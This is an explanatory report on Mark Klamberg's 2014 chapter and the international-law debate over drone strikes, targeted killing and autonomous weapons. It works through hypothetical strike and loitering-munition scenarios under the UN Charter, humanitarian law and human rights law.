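# Mark Klamberg on Drones, Autonomous Robots and Asymmetric Warfare under International Law

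## The 2014 chapter and the law it draws on

"International Law in the Age of Asymmetrical Warfare, Virtual Cockpits and Autonomous Robots" is a 2014 book chapter by Mark Klamberg, now professor of public international law at Stockholm University. Asymmetric warfare is conflict between sides of very unequal military strength, often a state against an armed group. A virtual cockpit is the control station from which a distant crew flies a drone, or uncrewed aircraft. "Autonomous robots" are what diplomats and lawyers now mostly call autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States wrote most of the relevant law between 1945 and 1977, before any of them flew armed drones in combat, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits these ways of fighting.

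The chapter covers pages 152–170 and was peer reviewed, according to the publication list in Stockholm University's *Mark Klamberg*. Searches turned up neither its text nor an abstract, so this report cannot state its exact question or thesis. The account below is based on the treaties, the debate of those years and Klamberg's other writing.

The book is better documented than the chapter. *International law and changing perceptions of security* (Ebbesson, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2014) collects nineteen contributions in honour of Said Mahmoudi, a Stockholm international lawyer. Klamberg was one of its five editors. Its premise is that security once meant defending the state against military threats, and that since 1945 the idea has widened to include individuals, societies and the environment. The contributors consider how this has affected different fields of law, on subjects including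 spent nuclear fuel, offshore wind farms and indigenous peoples living in isolation. The chapters closest to Klamberg's are by Ove Bring on the use of force under the UN Charter, Iain Cameron on private military companies and Pål Wrange on intervention in cyberspace. The publisher gives the date as 21 October 2014, and citations that give 2015 refer to the same chapter.

Klamberg was then a senior lecturer at Uppsala University, known mainly for work on other subjects. He had published several articles on Swedish electronic surveillance law, followed in 2013 by a long book on evidence in international criminal trials. He had also written a short Swedish piece on drone strikes in 2012. He returned to remote warfare in a 2017 chapter on legal gaps and wrote about military uses of artificial intelligence in 2023.

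### When a state may use force

Two bodies of law apply to any armed attack across a border, and much confusion about drones comes from failing to distinguish them. The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) determines whether a state may resort to force at all. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. *Pandora's box*, Casey-Maslen's 2012 article on drone strikes, treats the two separately and adds human rights law as a third framework. Human rights law matters most where there is no armed conflict, because officials may then kill only as a last resort, to protect life.

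Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state keeps its "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report its measures to the Council immediately, and its right to act lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article 2(4) also does not prohibit foreign strikes on a state's territory if its government consents, because the force is then not directed against that state.

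Self-defence has limits that do not appear in the text of Article 51. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks and that the response must be necessary and proportionate. Article 51 also does not say whether the attacker must be a state, so the legal case for drone strikes against armed groups depends heavily on how one interprets the article.

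A state can satisfy one body of law and violate the other. An air force that bombs a tank column during a war of aggression may comply with every rule of IHL even though the war itself is illegal. A state defending itself against invasion still may not shell a hospital full of patients. Under the preamble to the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, the treaty's protections apply without any distinction based on the origin of the conflict or the causes the parties espouse. Such a distinction would be impractical because nearly every belligerent claims to be the defender, and soldiers who lost all legal protection because their government was the aggressor would have little reason to spare anyone.

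### The rules on attack

That treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its Articles 48, 51 and 57 contain the three principles that recur in discussions of drones and robots.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Civilians lose their immunity only while they take a direct part, and an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include firing a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target.

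Proportionality concerns the civilians whom an attack on a lawful target will also hit. Under Article 51(5)(b) an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. A commander who reasonably expected an empty building has not broken the rule because a family turned out to be inside, and one who expected fifty deaths for the sake of a single rifleman has broken it even if the missile fails to explode. The treaty offers no common unit for lives and military advantage. (The proportionality of self-defence is another matter: there the comparison is between a state's whole use of force and what it needs to end or repel the attack.)

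Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions before an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

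Suppose a crew is watching a truck loaded with rockets, parked beside a market. The truck is a lawful target because its cargo makes it a military objective, but the shoppers are not. The crew's commander has to estimate how many of them a missile would kill and whether destroying the rockets could justify those deaths. If the truck is likely to drive into open country within the hour, and nobody is about to fire the rockets, waiting is feasible, and Article 57 then favours waiting. A drone's technical qualities matter legally because they affect how long its crew can wait. According to Tracz (2014), in *Drönarkriget*, a Swedish paper on drone warfare, the American Predator could fly some 700 kilometres from its base and then circle for more than 14 hours. A fast-jet pilot who is low on fuel cannot wait that long. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a drone crew arguably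 has to do more checking than the jet pilot, although both work under the same article.

The United States and Israel, both early users of armed drones, never joined the Protocol, but they accept distinction and proportionality as customary law. Customary law binds states through their general practice, whatever treaties they have signed. Most of the Protocol formally applies to wars between states, and the equivalent rules for wars against armed groups come largely from custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a large 2005 study that all three principles apply in those wars too.

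Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon can fail this review outright, for instance because nobody can aim it, or pass subject to conditions. A heavy bomb that is lawful against a desert airfield, for example, may be unlawful in a town. The review process is weak because each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the result and answers to no outside examiner.

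No article of the Protocol mentions drones or robots, but the International Court of Justice found in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". The current disagreement is about whether people can comply with the existing rules when they use such weapons, and whether compliance would be enough.

### Who decides to fire

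In everyday speech, people confuse drones with killer robots. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask whether a person or the machine decides to fire.

People decide whether a drone attacks. Casey-Maslen quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of a drone as "a remote-controlled pilotless aircraft or missile". In Tracz's description, an operator far away watches the pictures from the aircraft's cameras and sensors, and gives the signal to release the missiles once a target has been identified and an attack decided on. Tracz treats the drone as a flying platform for weapons, comparable to a warship or a helicopter that fires from long range, and cites Klamberg's 2012 piece when making that comparison. The comparison is fair as far as the rules on attack go, because the same missile does the same damage whether it comes from a drone or a helicopter, and in both cases a person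 has looked at the particular target before firing.

An autonomous weapon removes that last step. Bode and Huelss, two scholars of war at the University of Southern Denmark, make the same distinction between remote-controlled platforms such as drones and systems that act on data from their own sensors. Most lawyers start from the US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets" without further human intervention, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* quotes in a summary of Klamberg's 2023 article. The word "further" matters because somebody still builds the weapon, decides to deploy it and switches it on, although nobody approves the individual target. Klamberg considered the word "autonomous" misleading for this reason in 2023.

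The same summary calls drones an example of narrow AI, meaning software built for a single task, which shows how easily the categories are confused. A drone may well contain such software. An autopilot that holds altitude, or a program that keeps the camera on a moving car, automates part of the crew's work without taking over the decision to attack. An autonomous weapon, on the other hand, doesn't have to be sophisticated or able to fly. The Phalanx gun, which navies have mounted on ships since around 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself while a sailor stands by to stop it. It fits the American definition, but few people are troubled by it because it fires at fast metal objects over open sea.

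Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to verify targets and weigh the expected harm in advance, before the weapon has found those targets. A drone's crew and commander can make these judgements, and change their minds, until seconds before release. How good an advance judgement can be depends on how long the weapon will run, how large an area it will search and what else may be there. A person can manage such a forecast for one hour over an empty stretch of sea, but nobody has shown how to do it for a week over a city.

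### The debate of 2012 to 2014

In the two years before Klamberg's chapter came out, autonomous weapons went from a specialist interest to an item on the UN's agenda. Drones were already on it, and lawyers often treated the two together. *New technologies and warfare* (2012), the summer issue of the ICRC's journal, included articles by William Boothby on remote attack and Casey-Maslen on drone strikes, as well as one on banning autonomous weapons.

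In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its central legal claim was that such weapons could not comply with distinction and proportionality, because both depend on reading human intentions. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might understand the scene at once, while a machine might register one person charging and two with weapons. The report's other main objection was that no one could fairly be held responsible for deaths the weapons caused. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on the subject. The directive did not ban the weapons, but required that commanders and operators be able to exercise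 "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining "appropriate".

The Stop Killer Robots campaign followed in 2013. Hagström (2016), of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes it in *Mördarrobotar eller vapen som kan fatta etiska beslut* as a reaction to visions of intelligent military robots, and argues for a more structured debate focused on responsibility for how weapons are used. Linda Johansson, a robot ethicist in Stockholm, suggested in a thesis on automation in war that the laws of war needed reconsidering, according to KTH Royal Institute of Technology's *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*.

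The most influential official text came from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a report to the Human Rights Council in spring 2013, Heyns proposed a moratorium on the testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on a framework for them. He conceded that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic and might in some settings be more accurate than soldiers. His deeper doubt was whether a machine should hold the power of life and death over people, even if it performed well. In a report to the General Assembly on armed drones later that year, he instead treated the weapons as not inherently illegal and insisted that states apply the existing law properly.

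Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch in 2013 that it had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone might use it unlawfully. An autonomous submarine hunter in mid-ocean, for example, could operate without coming near civilians. Schmitt's argument seems to refute the claim that all such weapons must break the law of distinction, but it does not answer Heyns's objection.

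Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms. One protocol, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. The first meeting of experts, which was informal and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, took place in Geneva in May 2014, five months before the Mahmoudi volume came out. *An Analysis of the Meetings of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, reviewed three years of these meetings and found much discussion but little progress.

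## Drone strikes and wars against armed groups

Klamberg published a three-page article on drone strikes in 2012, with a title that translates as "Extrajudicial execution or legitimate warfare?" It appeared in *Internationella studier*, a journal of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. Tracz also cites it for the contrast between the rules on killing in war and in police work. In war, soldiers may kill an enemy fighter without first trying to capture him, unless he has surrendered or is wounded. In police work, officers may kill only as a last resort. The same missile strike can therefore be legitimate warfare under the rules of war and an extrajudicial execution under the rules for police.

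Tracz also interviewed Klamberg on 4 March 2013. Most of the views attributed to Klamberg below come from that interview, so they are not evidence of what he wrote in the 2014 chapter.

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal difficulties. State A has been fighting an armed group in state B for six years. The man who builds the group's roadside bombs has moved to state C, which is at peace, and rents a farmhouse there with his wife and two children. A drone crew based in A, 11,000 kilometres away, has watched the house for nine days. Every third morning he drives alone to a workshop in the hills. May the crew lawfully kill him?

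### Force on another state's territory

A's easiest justification would be C's consent. Yemen's government gave the United States permission for its drone strikes. Pakistan also agreed at first, but after relations worsened in 2011, Pakistani officials began to condemn the strikes as violations of sovereignty. The United States began notifying Pakistan of coming operations and treating silence as approval. Tracz, relying on the interview with Klamberg, calls this practice legally doubtful. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, wrote in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that a state must actually express its consent and that others may not merely presume it. A government may agree in private and protest in public, so outsiders cannot always tell whether it has consented.

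Even clear consent from C would not be enough to make A's strike lawful. In *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*, Heyns, Akande and colleagues (2016) argue that a strike must comply with the law on the use of force, IHL and human rights law. A owes its duties under IHL and human rights law to individuals, so C cannot waive them for the bomb-maker.

Without consent, A has to rely on self-defence, although C has attacked nobody and the group is not a state. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another. Governments have often interpreted the right more broadly. On 12 September 2001 the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in a resolution that named no attacking state. The United States, Britain and several others have since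 argued that a victim state may strike an armed group on foreign soil if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Otherwise, they say, a state would have to tolerate attacks from any territory that its neighbour cannot police. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that doubt this doctrine. They worry that it lets the victim state judge for itself whether the host has failed, which leaves weak states with less protection than strong ones. The Charter does not contain the doctrine and state practice is divided, so A would have only an arguable case.

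A would also have to show that force was necessary. If C's police could arrest the bomb-maker, a missile strike would be unnecessary. Pakistan's tribal areas along the Afghan border were a harder case because they had no regular police. Pakistan's army sometimes failed to act there and sometimes used great force, often doing terrible harm to civilians.

Klamberg accepted that the right of self-defence had expanded after September 2001, but said that the expanded right lapses once a terrorist threat comparable to an attack by a state no longer appears imminent. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, gave the American position in 2016, which is that a state already fighting a group lawfully need not show a new imminent attack before each strike. That position holds only if the fighting is continuous and the strike in C is part of it.

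### Whether there is a war, and where

The usual test for an armed conflict comes from the *Tadić* case. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that one exists within a state when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups". In later cases, judges assessed a group's organization by its command structure, weapons supply and ability to discipline members, and assessed the violence by the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, and the numbers of dead and displaced. Riots and isolated acts of terrorism do not meet the test.

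A's war with the group in B easily meets the requirement of protracted violence. There has been no fighting in C, and one missile would not amount to protracted violence, so A has to argue that its existing war extends to the farmhouse there.

Cullen (2017), in *The characterization of remote warfare under international humanitarian law*, argues that lawyers should interpret "armed conflict" in light of the law's object and purpose. With drone strikes, it is hard to say whether that purpose supports a low or a high threshold for armed conflict. The governments that extended the Geneva Conventions to civil wars in 1949 were trying to protect people, and a low threshold meant more protection for prisoners and the wounded. But the bomb-maker's family has less protection if there is an armed conflict, because A may then lawfully cause some civilian deaths.

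Some lawyers, including Michael Schmitt, hold that IHL applies to fighters wherever they go, because otherwise a fighter could escape attack by crossing a border and keep running the war from there. The ICRC rejected this view in 2015. It accepted that a war can spill over into a neighbouring country, but not that it extends to a state taking no part just because a fighter is there. If it did, people in a peaceful town could become lawful "collateral damage" because a fighter had rented the house next door. The argument about fighters escaping across borders is strongest where the local government has lost control, and weak in C, where police can make arrests.

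Klamberg's position in 2013 was closer to the ICRC's. He said that an armed conflict must be confined to one or more states and cannot cover the whole world. He thought there were good grounds for finding one in Afghanistan and possibly in northern Pakistan. Barnidge (2012), in *A Qualified Defense of American Drone Attacks in Northwest Pakistan*, defended the strikes there under IHL. Inger Österdahl, professor of international law at Uppsala, disagreed. She held that the American fight against terrorism was not an armed conflict in the legal sense, so human rights law applied and the killings were unlawful. The disagreement was partly factual, since fighters were constantly crossing the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Nothing comparable connects C with the war in B, and on Klamberg's view A would probably fail at this point.

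A could also end up in a second conflict. In its 2016 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC took the view that striking an armed group in another state without that state's consent starts an international armed conflict between the two states.

### Whether the bomb-maker is a lawful target

Even if the war does reach the farmhouse, A still has to show that this particular man is a lawful target. This is hard because armed groups rarely issue uniforms or membership lists. Under a test the ICRC proposed in 2009, a person with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the group that involves taking a direct part in hostilities, may be attacked at any time, even while asleep. Others who help the group remain civilians and lose their protection only during specific acts. These acts must be likely to harm the enemy's military or to harm protected people or property. They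 must also cause that harm in a single step and be meant to support one side against the other.

The ICRC's guidance treats planting or detonating a roadside bomb as direct participation, but assembling one in a workshop as only indirect. Under this test, A could destroy the workshop as a military objective, but could not target the bomb-maker himself unless he also planted bombs or planned attacks. Schmitt and other critics found this unrealistic, given how many soldiers such bombs had killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the ICRC's approach matches how lawyers have long treated munitions factory workers, who count as civilians although they also make things that kill soldiers. A bomb-maker is much closer to the fighting than a factory worker if he is preparing a device for tomorrow's ambush, but not if he is building up a stock. A may be unable to tell which he is doing from nine days of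 aerial video.

The United States has used a broader test. Rona (2012), in *The Last Word (for now) on Targeted Killings*, objected to US claims that it could target any "member" of al-Qaeda and any man of military age in a strike zone. Rona quoted Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that, except for Afghanistan and perhaps Israel, "there isn't a government on the planet that agrees with our legal rationale".

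The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher killed by a drone strike in Yemen in September 2011, shows how much depends on a person's role. In *Who May Be Killed?*, Chesney (2011) examined whether the United States could lawfully kill him, which required working out how al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch related to al-Qaeda itself and how al-Awlaki related to the branch. A year later the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, commenting on Rona's post, noted that a newspaper had called al-Awlaki the branch's former head, though he had never led it. Under the ICRC's test, a preacher can be targeted if he plans attacks, but not if he only recruits.

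In a "signature strike", the crew attacks people whose identity it does not know because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. Klamberg agreed with Heller that some of these strikes are lawful and others are not. He said that a fighter must carry weapons or otherwise contribute to the war effort, and that being a man of a certain age is not enough. The Obama administration reportedly counted all military-age men killed in the tribal areas as combatants, which he therefore considered incompatible with international law. He thought an attack on a group travelling with weapons in a car might be lawful, even if the crew had not confirmed that every passenger was a fighter. Whether the deaths of passengers not confirmed as fighters were lawful would then depend on the principles of distinction and proportionality.

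Klamberg's example needs some caution because, where farmers and wedding guests carry rifles, a weapon in a car is weak evidence against the passengers, who have the benefit of the doubt. The phrase "contribute to the war effort" is also much broader than the ICRC's test and could include a cook, but it is Tracz's paraphrase, and Klamberg may have been more exact.

If the bomb-maker is a lawful target, the remaining questions are fairly easy. A missile strike on the farmhouse would probably also kill three civilians, whom the crew has watched for nine days, while a strike on the hill road would probably kill only him. The road is therefore the better choice under Article 57. A commander who ordered the strike on the house could hardly claim not to have known about the children.

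### The same strike without a war

If IHL does not apply, hardly any of this reasoning holds. Under human rights law, the man's role in the group cannot by itself justify killing him, and driving to a workshop is not an imminent threat to anyone's life. A would have to ask C to arrest him, and the deaths of his family would be almost impossible to justify as a side effect.

Courts also examine the decisions that led to a shooting. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found a violation of the right to life by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border. A government that watches a man for nine days and then fires a missile at him without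 attempting an arrest would be in a worse legal position. Casey-Maslen concluded that drone strikes away from the battlefield will often violate fundamental human rights.

A could reply that its human rights treaties do not protect people in C. The European Court gave this argument some support in 2001, when it held that the victims of NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station were outside the bombing states' jurisdiction. In 2018, however, the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state must respect the right to life of anyone, including people abroad, whose life its actions affect directly and foreseeably. The United States has long rejected such a broad reading.

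States that want to kill suspects abroad therefore have a strong incentive to call the situation a war. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals*, an article on targeted killing in *Inter Gentes*, describes how some states have flexibly combined legal doctrines to widen the scope of armed conflict and escape the human rights ban on arbitrary killing. In autumn 2025, for example, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It had already begun destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year the attacks had killed more than a hundred people. The claim of armed conflict fits the *Tadić* test badly because smuggling, though enormously harmful, is not protracted armed violence against the United States.

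Klamberg's 2017 chapter in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare* concerns this general area. The publisher's contents list titles it "Exploiting Legal Thresholds, Fault-Lines and Gaps in the Context of Remote Warfare", while *TOAEP authors*, a page from CILRAP, a research centre where Klamberg is a fellow, lists it as "Legal Indeterminacy in the Modern Battlefield". The chapter follows others on the geographical reach of IHL, the classification of conflicts and human rights law. It is unclear from either title whom he accuses of exploiting the gaps or what he would do about them.

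### Does distance matter?

The analysis so far has not depended on the 11,000 kilometres between the crew and the farmhouse, which supports the comparison of drones with warships and helicopters. Militaries have also long attacked from a distance. Gill, van Haaster and Roorda (2017), in *Some Legal and Operational Considerations regarding Remote Warfare*, trace remote warfare to the bombing of enemy industry in the Second World War and the ballistic missiles of the Cold War. Ohlin (2016), in *Remoteness and Reciprocal Risk*, describes the history of modern weaponry as a search for ways to kill with the least possible danger to the operator. No rule of IHL requires attackers to put themselves at risk.

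The philosopher and lawyer Paul Kahn made the best-known opposing argument in 2002. Kahn argued that soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other. When one side faces no danger, that justification disappears and the killing becomes more like policing, where the person killed ought to be guilty of something. The argument captures why many people find drones disturbing, but it is too broad, because it would also forbid shelling a barracks at night from beyond the enemy's range. The bomb-maker also does threaten A's soldiers in B, even though he cannot harm the crew.

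Distance affects how the ordinary rules apply. A drone crew cannot take prisoners, so a government that sends only a drone has ruled out capture before the operation begins. The crew also cannot say that it fired in a hurry because it feared for its life. If the war extends to wherever its participants are, that is awkward for A too, because the drone crew's base in A and the officers driving to work there become military targets.

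### Better surveillance or easier war

The case for drones rests largely on what their crews can see. Beard (2009), in *Law and War in the Virtual Era*, recalls that law and lawyers had little role in the cockpits of the American bombers that burned Tokyo. A drone crew, by contrast, can send live pictures to a commander and a legal adviser and wait for an answer. Figures reported by Tracz also support the case for drones. Civilians made up 28% of those killed by American drones in Pakistan in 2008 and 16% in 2011, compared with 46% of those killed when Pakistan's own army moved into the tribal areas in 2008.

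These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which many observers considered the best source, estimated in August 2012 that strikes in Pakistan had killed between 474 and 881 civilians since 2004. That range is wide enough to allow much disagreement about the toll. The comparison with an army offensive is fair only if an offensive was the alternative. If the alternative was an arrest, or doing nothing, drones look much worse.

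Long surveillance gives a crew time to check its beliefs, but it can also make the crew confident in a mistake. On 29 August 2021 an American crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, convinced that the driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The crew fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the laws of war.

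Accountability after a strike is also weak. Human Rights Watch argued that only the armed forces should have command responsibility for American drone attacks unless the CIA showed it was ready to meet international requirements for accountability and redress. Schleusener points out that strikes moved between military and covert programmes after 2001, and that different congressional committees oversee the two under different standards of secrecy.

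Critics also say that governments are more willing to fight when force is cheap and riskless. Tracz found no evidence for this in 2013, though by September 2012 President Obama had ordered six times as many strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas as George W. Bush had in eight years. The later record doesn't fit a simple version of the claim, because American strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010 and had stopped by the end of 2018, even though drones kept improving.

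American arguments about war powers are better evidence for the critics. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. In November 2025 the Trump administration said the same of its strikes on boats, noting that it launched them mostly with drones, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. Both administrations used the low risk to Americans as a legal reason for not asking Congress. Defenders of drones can fairly answer that the Libyan campaign relied heavily on crewed aircraft, so the problem is any force that carries little risk for the side using it, and banning drones would not solve it.

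Such force probably also carries risks for the state that uses it. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, examines how replacing people with machines in combat affects the politics of violence. An armed group that cannot reach a drone's crew can still attack their compatriots. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to detonate a car bomb in Times Square on 1 May 2010, cited drone strikes as a reason he hated the United States.

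## Autonomous robots and the rules on attack

The text of the 2014 chapter is unavailable, so the best record of Klamberg's views on autonomous robots is his 2023 article "Regulatory Choices at the Advent of Gig Warfare", in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*. According to The Regulatory Review, Klamberg argued there that the word "autonomous" is misleading because people still control, supervise or develop these weapons. The Regulatory Review also reports his view that programmers can write the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack into software, as long as people keep checking the result.

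He is right about the word, and engineers use "autonomy" in a limited sense. Rinaudo writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims' Rights* (2026), a Lund University thesis, that the term in robotics is close to "automatic", meaning that the system picks one of several predefined actions in response to an input. A landmine does that, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

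Klamberg's conclusion that these weapons may therefore still comply with IHL needs more support. The law can bind the people who develop and use them, but those people may not know enough to obey it. A programmer who finished work four years before an attack cannot check the traffic on the night it happens. The person who launches the weapon usually doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

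### A road at night

How much the user needs to know depends on the circumstances, so lawyers test the rules on scenarios. The *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), offers governments scenarios for air, land and sea. The case below is invented.

Two states are at war, and one is moving tanks to the front along a 40-kilometre valley road. The other side's commander has twelve loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until their software matches something on the ground to a stored target profile, then dive into it. Each can search for ninety minutes. Enemy jamming will cut the radio link soon after launch, so nobody can watch the cameras or call a munition back. About 20 tanks and 40 army trucks will use the road tonight, along with about 1,000 civilian vehicles, as people leave the villages ahead of the fighting.

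Distinction depends first on the target profile. A tank is a military objective by nature, and its status rarely changes between launch and strike. A builder's truck that the army has requisitioned is a military objective only while the army uses it, and from the air it looks like a truck still in civilian use. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack such trucks carries a high risk of hitting similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

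Suppose 40 army trucks, 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road. If the software recognises 95% of the trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for them, it will flag 38 trucks and 50 civilian vehicles, so more than half of the strikes would hit civilians. Tanks have a more distinctive shape, so suppose the software recognises 95% of them and mistakes only one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. It will then flag 19 tanks and one civilian vehicle. If a curfew cuts civilian traffic to 50 vehicles, the expected share of wrong strikes falls from one in 20 to about one in 380. The commander's choice of where and when to use the weapon can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of its software.

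Even tank-like vehicles can be protected under the Geneva Conventions, because some armies use armoured personnel carriers as ambulances. A heat-sensing camera may not detect a red cross painted on one, so a target profile that covers troop carriers could direct a munition at the wounded.

IHL sets no permitted error rate. In the ICRC's view, launching the weapon is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. A strict reading could rule out even the tank profile on the busy road. Defenders of the weapon can reply that drone crews also misidentify vehicles, as in Kabul in 2021, and that the law does not treat every honest mistake as a violation. That is a fair reply to a demand for perfection, but it doesn't justify using the truck profile, where the commander can foresee that most of the dead will be civilians.

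Surrender is harder to plan for. After the first explosions, a tank crew may stop, climb out and raise their hands. They are then protected from attack, but a munition set to find tanks will still dive at theirs, whereas a drone crew could hold its fire.

### Weighing harm in advance

Proportionality applies to each "attack", and lawyers disagree about how many attacks one launch counts as. If all twelve munitions make up a single attack, the commander can weigh the death of one family against the destruction of a dozen tanks. If every strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the deaths from each strike against the destruction of that one tank.

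Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that counting every shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons, while counting every activation as one would permit far too much. He proposes grouping strikes that are close together in time and space. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), a commander activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, and counting targets gives eight. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the tanks in the platoon were close together and the other four were not.

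The ICRC takes a stricter view, treating each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before launch that every possible strike across the whole area and the full ninety minutes would be lawful. Kwik's approach would allow some grouping of strikes on a column bunched at a bridge, but would also require fresh checks at intervals, which this commander cannot make once the link is lost.

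Before launch, the commander can exclude the villages from the search area, choose the hours when the area is emptiest and limit the warhead's size. Conditions will still change after launch. A tank may pull in beside a bus at a fuel station. The first strike may block the bridge, so that the remaining tanks cannot reach the battle and destroying them gains much less. The software will still classify them as tanks, and it has no information about the battle.

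The duty to take precautions can be decisive here, because it requires the commander to compare the autonomous weapon with other ways of stopping the column. If a drone crew could do it with less danger to civilians and a similar military advantage, the commander would have to use the crew. Jamming does not always rule out a crew. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes how both Ukraine and Russia fly drones on thin fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming but limit range and mobility. A cable drone may be feasible on the near stretch of the road, so the case for releasing an autonomous weapon there is weak.

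On the far stretch, the commander can still shorten the search. Suppose a scout reports, forty minutes after launch, that six buses have turned onto the road. The commander may now have a duty under Article 57 to cancel the attack but no way to do so. Any fault would lie in the decision to launch for ninety minutes. Three twenty-minute launches, with a fresh look at the road before each, would leave much less time for surprises.

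Existing law probably allows the commander to release the munitions against tanks only, for a short time, on an empty stretch under curfew. It does not allow the commander to use the truck profile in refugee traffic. In cases between these two, the answer depends on forecasts about which reasonable commanders could disagree.

### Putting the rules into software

In the road case, the commander makes the legal judgments and the software only matches shapes. Klamberg's suggestion is more ambitious. According to The Regulatory Review, he thought distinction and proportionality could be turned into a calculation that separates civilians from combatants before the system acts.

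The usual objection is that these are judgements about context. The ICRC says that they "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula" and gives persuasive examples. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is taking part, though a camera would record the same theft in both cases. States also disagree about the meaning of a white flag, which France and Belgium interpret as surrender and the United States and Canada as a wish to talk. Proportionality is even harder to program, because the programmer would have to weigh civilian lives numerically against a military advantage that changes by the hour.

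Armies do use numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed approval from the president or the defence secretary for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to judge whether a strike was proportionate, and strikes expected to kill fewer civilians were not automatically considered proportionate.

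More cautious programming avoids much of the objection. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who defended autonomous weapons in *Out of the loop* in 2013, thought that people could set limits on civilian harm in advance for particular kinds of target. The commander on the valley road might forbid any strike when the camera shows another vehicle within 50 metres of the tank. The software then applies a limit that a person has chosen, instead of weighing lives itself. The limit can be stricter than the law, since no rule requires an army to attack every lawful target. But it can fail to protect people the camera can't see, such as a family asleep behind a wall.

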